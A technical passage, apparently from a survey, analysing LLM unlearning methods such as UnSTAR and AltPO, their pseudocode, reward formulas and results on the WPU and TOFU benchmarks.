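$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

This is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

If an answer such as "No, Varchi was from Italy" passed the filter, the model would train on the fact it was supposed to forget.

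Edit distance alone would not catch this kind of mistake. Changing "Varchi was Italian" to "Varchi was from Italy" takes eight edits, while changing it to "Varchi was French" takes only seven, so the false statement is closer to the original in spelling than the paraphrase is. Embeddings should do better, since "Italian" and "from Italy" mean nearly the same thing. But "Varchi was French" is also a short sentence about the same man's nationality, so its embedding may be fairly close too. Because neither measure checks whether a statement is true, a strict threshold could throw out good false answers along with rephrased truths, and a loose one could let both through.

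The question filter may also conflict with the search for harder paraphrases. "Which school did the boy with the lightning scar attend?" shares few words with the original question and doesn't name Harry. A strict filter could reject it, although someone might use a question like this to get around the unlearning.

### Two rounds with Hogwarts

Suppose the bank contains two paraphrases from Sinha and colleagues: "What is the magical institution where Harry Potter studies?" and "Where does Harry Potter receive his education as a student?" For simplicity, both have the false answer "Ilvermorny". The model's replies in this example are invented.

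In the first round, the model answers the question about which magical institution Harry attended with "Hogwarts". Because this is the true answer, the question stays in the bank. The model is then given "Ilvermorny" as a hint and prompted to justify it, and it writes that Harry studied there because it was North America's leading school of magic. The model is then fine-tuned on the question, "Ilvermorny" and the justification. As in STaR, the training example leaves out the hint, so the model learns to answer "Ilvermorny" without it.

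In the second round, the model gets the same question and answers "Ilvermorny", so the question is removed from the bank. The model then gets the other paraphrase. If the change has carried over, the model names a wrong school again, and this question is removed without any training. If the model answers "Hogwarts", it writes another justification and is trained again. Once both questions are gone, harder paraphrases can replace them.

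In Sinha and colleagues' published examples, each paraphrase has its own false answer, such as "Mystic School" or "Wizarding College", so the model trains on several incompatible answers about where Harry went to school. This may keep any one of them from becoming the new fixed answer, a little like Liu and colleagues' averaging over 20 substitute names.

### A mismatch in the pseudocode

The preprint also gives the loop as pseudocode. In the text, Sinha and colleagues compare the model's answer with the true answer, but in the pseudocode they compare it with the false one. They remove the question from the bank if the two answers differ, and train the model on the anti-sample if the answers match.

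The pseudocode would not unlearn anything if run as printed. The model would first answer "Hogwarts", which is not "Ilvermorny", so the pseudocode would remove the question from the bank at once. If the model instead answered "Ilvermorny", it would train on "Ilvermorny", most likely give the same answer again, and keep training indefinitely.

The simpler of two ways to fix this is to put the true answer back into the comparison, so that training stops once the model says something other than "Hogwarts", as the text describes. The other is to keep the false answer and swap the two outcomes, so that training stops only when the model says "Ilvermorny". The second rule is stricter, because training would continue if the model answered "Durmstrang", another school in the books, or said it didn't know, whereas the text's rule would stop it. The stricter rule would probably need more training,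 but whoever ran it would know what the model would say afterwards.

The rule in the text is almost certainly the intended one. Sinha and colleagues use the true answer in both their diagram of the method and their reward formula, and their symbols for the true and false answers differ only by a bar over the letter. Their experiments also changed the model's answers, which code following the printed line is very unlikely to have done.

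### Does the reward formula describe the method?

Zelikman and colleagues presented STaR as an approximation to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues adapted their formula. The model writes a rationale $z$ and then an answer $\hat{y}$. On the retain set it earns one point for the true answer $y$, and on the forget set it earns one point for anything else:

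$$J=\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}=y)\big]+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}\neq y)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement after it is true and 0 otherwise. The averages run over the rationales and answers that the model itself produces for question $x$. For a single question in the forget set, the gradient is

$$\nabla J_f=\mathbb{E}_{(z,\hat{y})\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}\neq y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\hat{y},z\mid x)\big]$$

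In other words, let the model answer many times, ignore every attempt that ends in "Hogwarts", and make the other attempts more likely.

The reward gives any wrong answer the full point, regardless of the quality of its rationale. Since the reward doesn't favor plausible answers, any plausibility in the unlearned model's answers comes from the false answers it trained on.

Some answers could also count as successes without being wrong. In the preprint, the true answer is "Hogwarts School of Witchcraft and Wizardry", so a literal comparison would count "Hogwarts" as a success. A looser comparison would fix that case but might still miss a description of the school that avoids its name. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* reports a similar problem with gradient ascent and its variants. Lowering the probability of one answer raised the probability of its rephrasings, and automated metrics misreported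 how much the model had forgotten. UnSTAR trains towards a named replacement, which may reduce this effect, but its test could still count a rephrased true answer as a success.

A bigger problem is that the formula and the loop train the model in opposite cases. Under the formula, the model learns from its own wrong answers and gets no gradient from right ones. In the loop, a wrong answer removes the question from the bank without any training, and only a right answer leads to fine-tuning. STaR does train on the model's own successes, and the formula describes that step well, but UnSTAR omits the step.

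Following the formula strictly would hardly work at the start. If the model outputs "Hogwarts" 98% of the time, only one attempt in fifty scores a point. Sinha and colleagues also describe using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The model would then output "Hogwarts" every time and never score a point.

The hint gets around this, but at a price. Once the prompt contains "Ilvermorny", the model's text is no longer a sample of what it would ordinarily write. Zelikman and colleagues noticed the same thing about their own hinted rationales and suggested treating them as "off-policy" data, meaning samples from a different process than the one in training. The standard correction multiplies each example by

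$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde{y},z\mid x)}{g(\tilde{y},z\mid x)}$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the false answer and $g$ is the probability of the same text from the process that wrote it. Suppose the model would write a certain false answer and justification once in a million attempts without the hint, and once in a thousand with it. Then $w$ is 0.001, and the example should count for a thousandth of its normal weight. Sinha and colleagues' formula has no such correction, and their fine-tuning step simply trains on the example.

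What UnSTAR does at each fine-tuning step is better described by an ordinary imitation loss:

$$L=-\log\pi_\theta(\tilde{y}\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x,\tilde{y})$$

The first term is the usual counterfactual loss. The second raises the probability of the justification after the model has answered "Ilvermorny". UnSTAR is therefore counterfactual tuning with a rationale added, and the reinforcement-learning formula is of little use for predicting how it will behave. UnSTAR can change an answer quickly, probably because it gives unlikely text full weight.

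The order of the text also matters to the loss. In STaR the rationale comes before the answer, so the model can use it to work out the answer. In the Ilvermorny example the answer comes first, and because language models write from left to right, the model has already answered when it starts its justification. The justification can still affect the answer indirectly, because it repeats that Harry studied at Ilvermorny and training on it changes the same weights. It also takes up most of the example, with 24 words to the answer's one. *CiPO* (2026) later applied backward-written reasoning to models that reason before they answer.

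### When a wrong answer is not enough

UnSTAR stops working on a question as soon as the model gives a different answer. Suppose that after some training, the model gives "Ilvermorny" a probability of 0.50, "Hogwarts" 0.45 and everything else 0.05. Under greedy decoding it answers "Ilvermorny", so UnSTAR removes the question from the bank.

Most chatbots don't always give their most likely answer, though. They draw answers at random according to their probabilities. If ten people ask this model where Harry studied, the chance that at least one of them hears "Hogwarts" is

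$$1-(1-0.45)^{10}\approx 0.997$$

or about 99.7%.

These numbers are made up, but the procedure would naturally stop near a tie. Because the anti-sample doesn't contain "Hogwarts", that answer loses probability mainly as other answers gain. The procedure removes the question from the bank at the first check after "Ilvermorny" overtakes "Hogwarts". A large training step may carry the model well past that point, and training on later paraphrases may lower "Hogwarts" further, but the procedure can stop without either. Stopping near a tie falls short even of Sinha and colleagues' own objective, since the expected reward at these probabilities is 0.55 out of a possible 1.

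Checking the most likely answer makes more sense in STaR, which aims for a model that usually answers correctly. When someone wants a fact kept private, a single leak can expose it. To keep the chance that the model answers "Hogwarts" at least once in ten tries below 5%, the probability of that answer on each try must fall to about 0.5%.

Whoever is doing the unlearning has the model's weights, so a better test would be to compute the probability of "Hogwarts" directly. They could also draw 20 answers and keep training if any of them names the school. The model in the example would pass the 20-answer test only about six times in a million. A model that still said "Hogwarts" 5% of the time would pass it 36% of the time, but the test would catch models that are almost as likely to say "Hogwarts" as the false answer.

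UnSTAR's paraphrases can reveal that the model has changed its answer to one wording of a question but not to another. But if the procedure checks only the most likely answer to each wording, "Hogwarts" could still be a close second for all of them.

### Forgetting one link between two things

Sinha and colleagues distinguish two goals. Targeted unlearning removes everything about a target, such as a person, and preserves the model's answers to unrelated questions. Fine-grained targeted unlearning removes only the link between the target and one other entity, and keeps other facts about both. For example, after the link between Harry Potter and Hogwarts is removed, the model's answers should no longer state that Harry went there, but they should still identify Harry as a wizard and Hogwarts as a school of magic in the United Kingdom.

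This would be useful outside fiction. Someone might want a model to stop connecting their name with an old address but still answer questions about their published work. A method that removed all information about them would remove the published work too.

UnSTAR needs no special loss for this. Its precision depends on which questions go into the forget set and which go into the retain set. Sinha and colleagues' definitions put every question in exactly one of the two, but some facts imply others. For example, Harry belongs to Gryffindor, a house at Hogwarts, and Dumbledore is both his headmaster and the head of Hogwarts. If the model keeps these facts, anyone, perhaps including the model, can use them to work out that Harry went to Hogwarts, but if it loses them, the unlearning has removed more than the link between Harry and Hogwarts.

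The question "Where did Harry Potter study?" can also be reversed to "Which famous wizard went to Hogwarts?", which concerns the same fact. But all five paraphrases that Sinha and colleagues print name Harry and ask for the school. A model could learn to answer all five with "Ilvermorny" and still name Harry when asked who attended Hogwarts.

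## What UnSTAR's experiments show about efficiency and precision

Sinha and colleagues claim two main advantages for UnSTAR. They say that misleading rationales "accelerate the unlearning process", and that UnSTAR is precise enough to remove one association and leave related knowledge alone, which they say no earlier method could do. Both claims appear unchanged in the abstract of the 2025 journal version. The experiments in the 2024 preprint give some support to the claim about precision and almost none to the claim about speed.

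### A test built for another model

In the preprint, Sinha and colleagues applied UnSTAR to Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, an open-weight model. They trained it with LoRA on a laptop chip with 18 GB of memory, which is little for training a model whose weights alone take up about 14 GB at 16 bits each. They compared UnSTAR with eight other methods on five sets of people from WPU, the Wikipedia dataset that Liu and colleagues built to test their revised version of "Who's Harry Potter".

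Two features of WPU make the comparison harder to interpret. First, Liu and colleagues kept only questions that Llama 2 could answer, and Mistral may never have been able to answer some of them. Unless someone filtered the questions again for Mistral, any it couldn't answer would count as forgotten before training began. UnSTAR would remove those from its question bank at the first check and never train on them.

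Second, most of the methods that Liu and colleagues tested train on a person's Wikipedia page, which averages about 1,100 tokens, and are then evaluated on questions in a format they did not train on. UnSTAR trains on paraphrases of question-and-answer pairs. If those pairs included the test questions, UnSTAR trained on close copies of the test. The same concern applies to the retain questions, because UnSTAR also trains on its retain set.

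### Five scores, each relative to the best method

The comparison uses five scores from Liu and colleagues. When a score has several parts, they combine them with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any part is low. For unlearning efficacy, the formula is

$$E=\frac{2\,(1-R)\,P}{(1-R)+P}$$

Here $P$ is GPT-4's rating of how well the reply hides the true answer, rescaled from 0 to 1. $R$ is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the true answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's reply.

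Both parts are needed because word overlap is a poor test of a leak. If the true answer is "Hogwarts School of Witchcraft and Wizardry", the reply "Hogwarts" contains only one of its six words, so $1-R$ is 0.83 even though the reply reveals the answer. The reply "Enchanted School of Magic" contains two of the six words and gets only 0.67, although it doesn't reveal the answer. GPT-4 should detect the leak in the first reply and set $P$ to zero, which makes the whole score zero.

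Sinha and colleagues report these results for UnSTAR, gradient ascent and the revised "Who's Harry Potter" method:

| Score | What it measures | UnSTAR | Gradient ascent | Revised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning efficacy | Hiding true answers about the forgotten people | 100 | 84 | 68 |
| Model utility | Correct, sensible answers about linked pages and celebrities | 100 | 13 | 87 |
| Response quality | Fluent, relevant replies about the forgotten people, with little repetition | 92 | 0 | 100 |
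| Hallucination avoidance | Share of replies saying that the information is unavailable | 83 | 100 | 86 |
| Adversarial robustness | Efficacy under the more damaging of two attacks | 91 | 100 | 69 |

One attack puts up to 100 questions about other people, each with a normal answer, before the real question. The other adds numerical vectors to the input, tuned to make the model begin its response with something like "Here's the answer". Liu and colleagues tested a method that simply instructs Llama 2 to act as if it had never heard of the forgotten people, and the first attack cut that method's efficacy from 83 to 5.

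UnSTAR's lowest score is 83, while gradient ascent ruins the model and the revised method scores below 70 twice. UnSTAR also ranks first in both efficacy and utility, which is unusual, since Liu and colleagues found that methods that hid more about the forgotten people generally removed some of the model's other knowledge.

Each score is divided by the highest score that any of the nine methods achieved on that measure, so 100 means only that a method did best. UnSTAR's efficacy of 100 doesn't mean that it hid every answer, and its 92 for response quality can't be compared with its 83 for hallucination avoidance.

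The scaling puts an upper limit on the other methods' unscaled efficacy. UnSTAR's cannot be above 100, so the revised method's cannot be above about 68. Yet Liu and colleagues measured their method at 86 on Llama 2 when it had to forget two people. Its score therefore fell by at least 18 points in the new comparison, while the score for gradient ascent, which they measured at 88, may have fallen by as little as four. On their figures, even a perfect method would have beaten theirs by only 14 points, compared with UnSTAR's lead of 32.

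Perhaps the revised method works badly on Mistral, but it did transfer to another model, Llama 3 8B, where Liu and colleagues saw similar trends. They also tried three learning rates for every method and reported the best, and a rival run with less tuning would look worse than it should. Without the unscaled scores and the training settings, it is hard to say how much of UnSTAR's lead is due to its method.

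### How false answers score 83 for refusals

The hallucination score is a strange way to evaluate UnSTAR, because UnSTAR trains a model to give specific false answers and the score is supposed to reward the opposite. GPT-4 sorts replies into two classes: those that give specific information, true or false, and those that indicate that the information is unknown or that the person is fictional or doesn't exist. Only the second class earns credit, so a reply like "Harry studies at Mystic School" should earn none.

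The other measures penalize falsehoods much less. The instructions for the privacy rating tell GPT-4 to give full marks to "non-factual information", and those for response quality tell it to count invented facts about a forgotten person as appropriate. So a model that fluently makes up facts should score very well on efficacy and response quality, but close to zero on hallucination avoidance. UnSTAR scores well on all three.

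Part of the explanation is that hallucination scores are scaled relative to the top score, which belongs to gradient ascent. That score probably doesn't mean the model learned to admit ignorance. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a Llama 2 model trained with gradient ascent answered a question about Benedetto Varchi's professions with a string of V's. GPT-4 had no class for gibberish when it graded the replies, so it put 69% of gradient ascent's replies in the "unavailable" class, while giving them very low quality scores. If the rate was similar on Mistral, UnSTAR's score of 83 would correspond to about 57% of replies.

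Sinha and colleagues print more than a hundred replies about Harry Potter's schooling from a model that learned to name false schools during unlearning. Only two look at all like denials. One says that Harry does not attend MIT, in reply to a garbled paraphrase that mentions it. The other, also prompted by a garbled question, says that Harry's "earning plant" is not a real location.

Mistral had probably learned little about some of these people before unlearning, since Liu and colleagues excluded celebrities from the forget set. If Mistral responds that it can't find anyone called Benedetto Varchi, UnSTAR counts the reply as different from the true answer and leaves the refusal intact. GPT-4 then gives credit for it. Mistral's scores before any unlearning would show whether this happened. If they were already high, the score of 83 would mostly reflect how little Mistral had learned about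 minor historical figures, rather than the effect of anti-samples.

### No run without the rationales

The evidence of efficiency in the preprint's main text is one curve, which tracks UnSTAR over about 100 iterations. Without a running time or a curve for another method, we can't tell whether 100 iterations is fast. An iteration can also involve more work than an ordinary training step, because the model may have to answer a question and write a justification before it trains. For comparison, Liu and colleagues report an average training time of under ten minutes per unlearned model on two workstation graphics cards.

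More importantly, Sinha and colleagues did not compare UnSTAR with a version that trains on the false answers alone. Without that comparison, the curve can't show that rationales accelerate unlearning, because the false answers alone could have produced it.

A rationale could even slow things down. Fine-tuning usually averages the loss over all the tokens in the training text. With $n_a$ tokens in the false answer $\tilde{y}$ and $n_z$ in the rationale $z$, the loss is

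$$L=-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(\tilde{y}\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x,\tilde{y})}{n_a+n_z}$$

If each word is one token, the 24-word justification in the Ilvermorny example cuts the weight on the answer's term from 1 to 1/25. Most of the training then teaches the model to write about wizarding schools in North America. But repeating the link between Harry and Ilvermorny may help the change carry over to new wordings. The formula doesn't show which effect is larger.

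To find out, someone would have to train several copies of the same model on the same questions and false answers, changing only the text that follows the answer:

| Text after the false answer | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The speed of false answers alone |
| A rationale for that answer | The total effect of adding a rationale |
| The same claim reworded, at equal length | Whether repetition is enough |
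| True text on another subject, at equal length | The effect of longer examples |
| A rationale for a different false answer | Whether the reason has to fit the answer |

Each copy would need the same retain questions and the same total weight on the answer, so that the dilution above doesn't determine the result. The experimenter would record how much training it took to bring the probability of the true answer below a fixed level, such as 1%, on wordings the model had not trained on. UnSTAR's stopping rule would be too noisy for this. The experimenter would also need to repeat the experiment over many facts and random seeds.

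Any measure of efficiency must also include the time spent writing the rationales. Suppose unlearning takes 40 steps with false answers alone, and adding rationales reduces this to 30 but doubles the time per step. The procedure then takes 25% fewer steps but 50% more time.

The reworded claim in the third row matters most because it is close to what UnSTAR trained on in the Harry Potter example. UnSTAR prompted the model to give a convincing-sounding rationale for the new answer. The preprint's appendix lists 17 of the resulting "misleading explanations", and none contains a reason. "Harry studies education at Mystic School" is typical. Zelikman and colleagues left open how to filter out bad reasoning when questions are easy to get right by luck, and UnSTAR faces the same problem because it counts almost any answer as a success.

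The 17 explanations match, word for word, the last 17 answers that Sinha and colleagues list as the model's output after unlearning. The model may have memorized the explanations and repeated them, or someone may have pasted the same lines under both headings. At most, the appendix shows the model repeating short false statements it was trained on, not changing a belief in response to arguments.

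### Ten schools for one pupil

The rest of the printed answers are more informative. They follow the list of paraphrases almost line by line, so we can match most replies to their questions. The word "Hogwarts" never appears, which is a good result for Sinha and colleagues. The test isn't severe, because all the paraphrases mention Harry by name and many are nearly identical, but the result is consistent across more than a hundred wordings.

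The replies name ten different replacement schools, and tiny changes in the question can change which one the model gives. Asked "Where does Harry Potter study?", the model answers that he studies at the Enchanted Academy. When the question leaves out the surname, the answer is Mystic School. About a quarter of the replies name a "Magical Academy", which isn't among the 20 false answers printed in the appendix, and one reply places this academy at Mystic College.

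Some of this inconsistency was in the training data. UnSTAR generated false answers by prompting the model for 20 words similar to the true answer, so the anti-samples named many schools, sometimes two in the same example. Ye and colleagues later measured how contradictory samples affect a model.

Whether the inconsistency is a fault depends on the purpose. If the aim is only to keep "Hogwarts" out of the replies, ten different wrong schools work as well as one, and perhaps better, because users are less likely to firmly believe any one false answer, such as the Enchanted Academy. But anyone who asks twice will notice that the model is making things up, which can suggest that someone has tampered with this fact, particularly if the model answers every other question about Harry consistently.

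UnSTAR also generates many examples. The appendix lists more than a hundred paraphrases for a single fact. Some are unusable, such as "Where is Harry's earning plant located?", and one has a fragment of a web address in the middle. WPU has almost five forget questions per person, so at the same rate UnSTAR would generate and check around 500 paraphrases to make a model forget one person. It would train only on those that still produced the true answer, which might be a small fraction, but generating and checking the rest also takes computing time. The use of a laptop is therefore better evidence of low memory use than of speed.

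### Whether UnSTAR cut only one link

Sinha and colleagues return to the link between Harry Potter and Hogwarts to support their precision claim. They contrast UnSTAR with Eldan and Russinovich's method, which removed far more from the model than the name of the school.

The contrast is real, but the tasks differ. Eldan and Russinovich wanted their model to forget the entire series, so its failure to recognise Harry as a wizard is an intended result. Its answers can't show what would happen if someone used the same technique to remove only the link to Hogwarts, perhaps by replacing that one name and leaving "Quidditch" and "Slytherin" alone.

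Sinha and colleagues have a stronger case against the revised method, which Liu and colleagues designed to unlearn everything about a person. It replaces all the model's information about that person with an average of its outputs about 20 other people, so it has no obvious way to remove facts about the person's school while keeping those about their friends. UnSTAR can be more selective because it starts from a single question.

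Several older techniques can also target a single fact. Gradient ascent, NPO and plain counterfactual tuning can all train on the Hogwarts question alone, with questions about Harry's friends in the retain set, and model editing is designed to change single facts. The claim that earlier work could not do this is too strong without a test that gives these methods the same question, retain set and follow-up questions.

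UnSTAR's high utility score is good evidence that it did less damage to knowledge of linked subjects and celebrities than the eight rival methods did, provided the test questions were not also training questions. But none of the retain questions concerns the forgotten person, so the score can't show whether UnSTAR can remove one fact about someone and keep others.

The printed replies about Harry suggest that some neighbouring knowledge survived. The model still describes him as a pupil who learns magic, and when asked where his magical school is, it answers "the mystical land of Britain". This evidence is weak because many of the questions already mention magic, and false school names such as Arcaneum and Spellbound Institute also suggest it. The reply about Britain could be related knowledge that the model was right to keep, or part of the fact it was supposed to lose, since Hogwarts is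 in Britain and the Enchanted Academy has no location.

WPU already contains most of what a proper test would need, since it has several questions about each person. Someone could make Llama 2 forget one fact, such as that Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Rantzau, and then check whether it still answered that he was a professor of history in Berlin. The 476 forget questions allow 476 possible trials, instead of the single Harry Potter example. Each trial should also include the reversed question, which here would ask which historian was born in Rantzau.

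## AltPO and the model's own alternative answers

UnSTAR's experiments did not test the false answers separately from their rationales. Alternate Preference Optimization (AltPO) uses false answers alone. In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) have a model write several plausible false answers to each question in the forget set, then train it to prefer those answers to the true one.

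### Why suppression and refusals can end in gibberish

Suppression methods such as NPO train a model to avoid certain answers without training it to give others in their place. When Mekala and colleagues asked an NPO-trained model about the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author whose father is a civil engineer, its reply began "bHs she San's his el friend" and continued with similar nonsense.

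Refusal training supplies a reply, but an unnatural one. A model that has learned to answer questions about authors in full, specific sentences gives "I don't know" a very low probability. Mekala and colleagues argue that raising that probability requires larger changes to the weights, which can damage the model's writing. When they used DPO with refusals as the winning answers, the model answered a question about another author's father with "hh alloof. hopefully."

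Incoherent answers can also leak information. If a model writes fluently about 180 authors but produces gibberish about 20, anyone can tell which authors its owner wanted removed.

A false answer such as "her father is a florist" avoids both problems because it stays close to the sentence the model would have written and changes only the facts.

### Five false answers to one question

One of the forget questions asks what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents do for a living, and the true answer is that her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed. Mekala and colleagues show the model the question and this answer, then ask for another answer with plausible changes to the facts. They leave worked examples out of the prompt because these biased the model's answers.

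They repeat the request five times, drawing each reply at random according to the model's probabilities. For Hsiao's parents, they got:

1. a florist and a renowned chef
2. a renowned chef and a leading scientist
3. a renowned chef and a leading scientist, in exactly the same words
4. a dentist and a financial advisor
5. an audiologist and a veterinarian

AltPO samples several alternative answers because a model trained on only one tends to repeat it with confidence. Training on incompatible answers should leave the model less sure of any of them.

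The duplicate shows that five samples don't guarantee five different answers. In a more worrying printed example, the model was asked how the professions of Rajeev Majumdar's parents influenced his work. Two of the five alternatives said his father was a painter and his mother an author, and two more mentioned painting or art together with literature. Mekala and colleagues don't print the true answer, but this much agreement could mean that the model was repeating what it knew. They acknowledge that a model that follows instructions poorly may reveal the original facts, but they describe no filter like UnSTAR's to catch this.

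### How the loss favors the false answer

AltPO uses the DPO loss, with a false answer as the winner and the true answer as the loser. Let $a$ be the false answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and let $t$ be the same ratio for the true answer. The loss is then

$$L_{AltPO}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{t}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]-w_r\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

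The first average runs over the forget questions and their alternatives. The last term is the usual retain loss, with weight $w_r$.

Each update raises the log-probability of the alternative and lowers that of the true answer, both with the weight

$$W=\frac{2}{1+(a/t)^{\beta}}$$

When unlearning starts, $a$ and $t$ are both 1, so $W$ is 1. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the answer about the civil engineer is 20 tokens long, and training has made each of those tokens a quarter as likely. The whole answer is about a trillion times less likely ($4^{20}$). If the alternative hasn't changed, $(a/t)^{\beta}$ is $4^2$, or 16, and $W$ falls to 2/17, about 0.12. If each token of a 20-token alternative has also become twice as likely, $W$ falls to 2/65, about 0.03.

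With $a$ fixed at 1, this is exactly NPO's weight, so AltPO amounts to NPO with added training towards a false answer. The florist, the dentist and the audiologist are each paired separately with the same true answer. One pass through the data therefore trains the model against the true answer five times and towards each alternative once.

### What TOFU measures

Mekala and colleagues tested AltPO on the TOFU benchmark. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU* around 200 authors invented by GPT-4, so that a model could have learned the facts about them from only one place. At first, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "shadows" and "whispers". The researchers then chose each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the titles from real books.

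Fine-tuning on the resulting 4,000 questions and answers raised Llama-2-7B's word overlap with the true answers from 0.36 to 0.98. The task is then to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions).

The main test of forgetting compares true statements with false ones. For example, Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $p$ of that answer and five false versions $f_1,\dots,f_5$, such as one that says she writes romance. The truth ratio is

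$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(f_i\mid x)^{1/|f_i|}}{P(p\mid x)^{1/|p|}}$$

where $|p|$ is the number of tokens in $p$, and the exponents correct for length. A low ratio means that the model favors the truth. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning makes the exact wording of the original answer unusually likely.

They compute this ratio for every forget question, once with the unlearned model and once with a retain model, which never saw the forgotten authors. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then checks whether the two sets of ratios could come from the same distribution. The test converts the largest gap between their cumulative curves into a p-value, which is the benchmark's forget quality score. A p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass.

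A pass means only that the test found no significant difference between the models, and passing is easier with fewer questions. By the standard large-sample formula, the smallest gap that fails is about 0.10 with 400 questions and about 0.30 with 40. Before any unlearning, Llama 2 scores $2.2\times10^{-20}$ on the largest forget set but $1.9\times10^{-4}$ on the smallest.

TOFU's other main score, model utility, measures how well the model still answers questions about real authors, world facts and the remaining invented authors. It is the harmonic mean of nine measurements.

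Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods, and none passed the test on the smallest forget set. Mekala and colleagues later tuned the settings of every method they compared, and even gradient ascent passed on that set, scoring 0.24. Some of the apparent progress since the first TOFU results therefore comes from better tuning.

### AltPO's results on TOFU

Forget quality depends on the probabilities of prewritten sentences, so a model can score well on it while writing gibberish. Mekala and colleagues added two checks on what the model writes about the forgotten authors. In the first, GPT-4o mini judges whether each reply is coherent and consistent with the question, and it accepts refusals and invented facts. The second scores each reply with a gibberish detector and uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare these scores with those for the retain model's replies.

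For Llama 2 and the largest forget set, the results were:

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Share of sensible replies | Gibberish test (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | $2.2\times10^{-20}$ | 0.62 | 1.00 | $1.7\times10^{-4}$ |
| Gradient ascent | $2.4\times10^{-7}$ | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.003 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 | $1.5\times10^{-13}$ |
| DPO with refusals | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 | near 0 |
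| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Retain model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

NPO and AltPO scored about the same on TOFU's forgetting test, but only a fifth of NPO's replies about forgotten authors made sense. Most of the AltPO replies that lost points had small changes to an author's name. On the middle forget set, the two methods again had similar forget quality (0.24 for NPO and 0.26 for AltPO), but only 35% of NPO's replies made sense, compared with 83% of AltPO's.

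AltPO did worse on Llama 3.2 3B. It still passed on forget quality, averaging 0.51 over three runs, but it failed the gibberish test with a p-value of $2.8\times10^{-5}$. This failure may not mean much, because both Llama models also failed the test before unlearning, when almost all their replies were sensible. The test seems to detect harmless differences in style as well as nonsense.

### Which parts of AltPO matter

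Mekala and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The last column below uses the same large-sample formula to convert each p-value back into the approximate gap between the two curves, because some differences look larger than they are in p-values and others are hard to see.

| Training on the forget set | Forget quality | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.2\times10^{-20}$ | 0.34 |
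| Imitate the alternatives | $2.2\times10^{-15}$ | 0.29 |
| AltPO without the true answer as loser | $2.5\times10^{-12}$ | 0.26 |
| Imitate the alternatives, with gradient ascent on the true answer | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.05 |

Training the model to imitate false answers barely moved it towards the retain model. Nearly all the improvement came from also making the true answer less likely. Doing this with gradient ascent was enough to pass, but only about half the replies were sensible afterwards.

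This counts against plain counterfactual tuning, though imitation may still change what a model says. After enough training on alternative answers such as "florist" and "dentist", a model may never call Hsiao's father a civil engineer, yet still assign "civil engineer" a much higher probability than GPT-4's five false answers, which it never trained on. Forget quality would reflect that gap. UnSTAR also trains by imitation, so it could leave the same gap.

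The number of alternatives had a smaller effect than the p-values suggest:

| Alternatives per question | Forget quality | Approximate gap | Model utility | Self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Training with a single alternative answer closes most of the original gap of 0.34, enough for a marginal pass. Using five alternatives widens the margin to a comfortable one.

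The drop at ten alternatives may come from the training schedule. To keep compute equal across methods, Mekala and colleagues gave AltPO two passes through the data with five alternatives, instead of ten passes with one. Under the same rule, ten alternatives would get a single pass. Their settings also raise the learning rate gradually over the first pass, so the model may never have trained at the full learning rate.

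A different model from the one being unlearned can write the alternatives. When a base Llama 2 that had never seen the invented authors wrote all five, forget quality was 0.71, about the same as with the unlearned model's own answers. With only one alternative per question, forget quality was 0.44 using the outside model and 0.06 using the model's own answers, possibly because a model that doesn't know the facts can't include them in its false answers.

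### When the answer comes back reworded

AltPO lowers the probability of one wording of the true answer. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* shows how this kind of suppression can fail, using another question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa. The original model answered that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model still answered, "She mainly writes in English," even though the probability of the original answer had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06 and word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20, which would suggest successful unlearning.

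The paper calls this the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to 1, so lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others. Suppose the original sentence has a probability of 0.60 and a rewording has 0.20. If training cuts the original to 0.06 and the other answers grow in proportion, the rewording rises to 0.47. The answers that were already likely gain the most, and they are mostly rewordings of the original.

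To check this, the researchers sampled many answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. A language model judge rated the most probable answers closest in meaning to the true ones. After unlearning with NPO, the model's replies were almost as close to the true answers, and much closer than a retrained model's. Early in training, both gradient ascent and NPO made the likely rewordings of the true answers more probable. Gradient ascent later broke the model, which made the rewordings improbable too, but under NPO they stayed probable.

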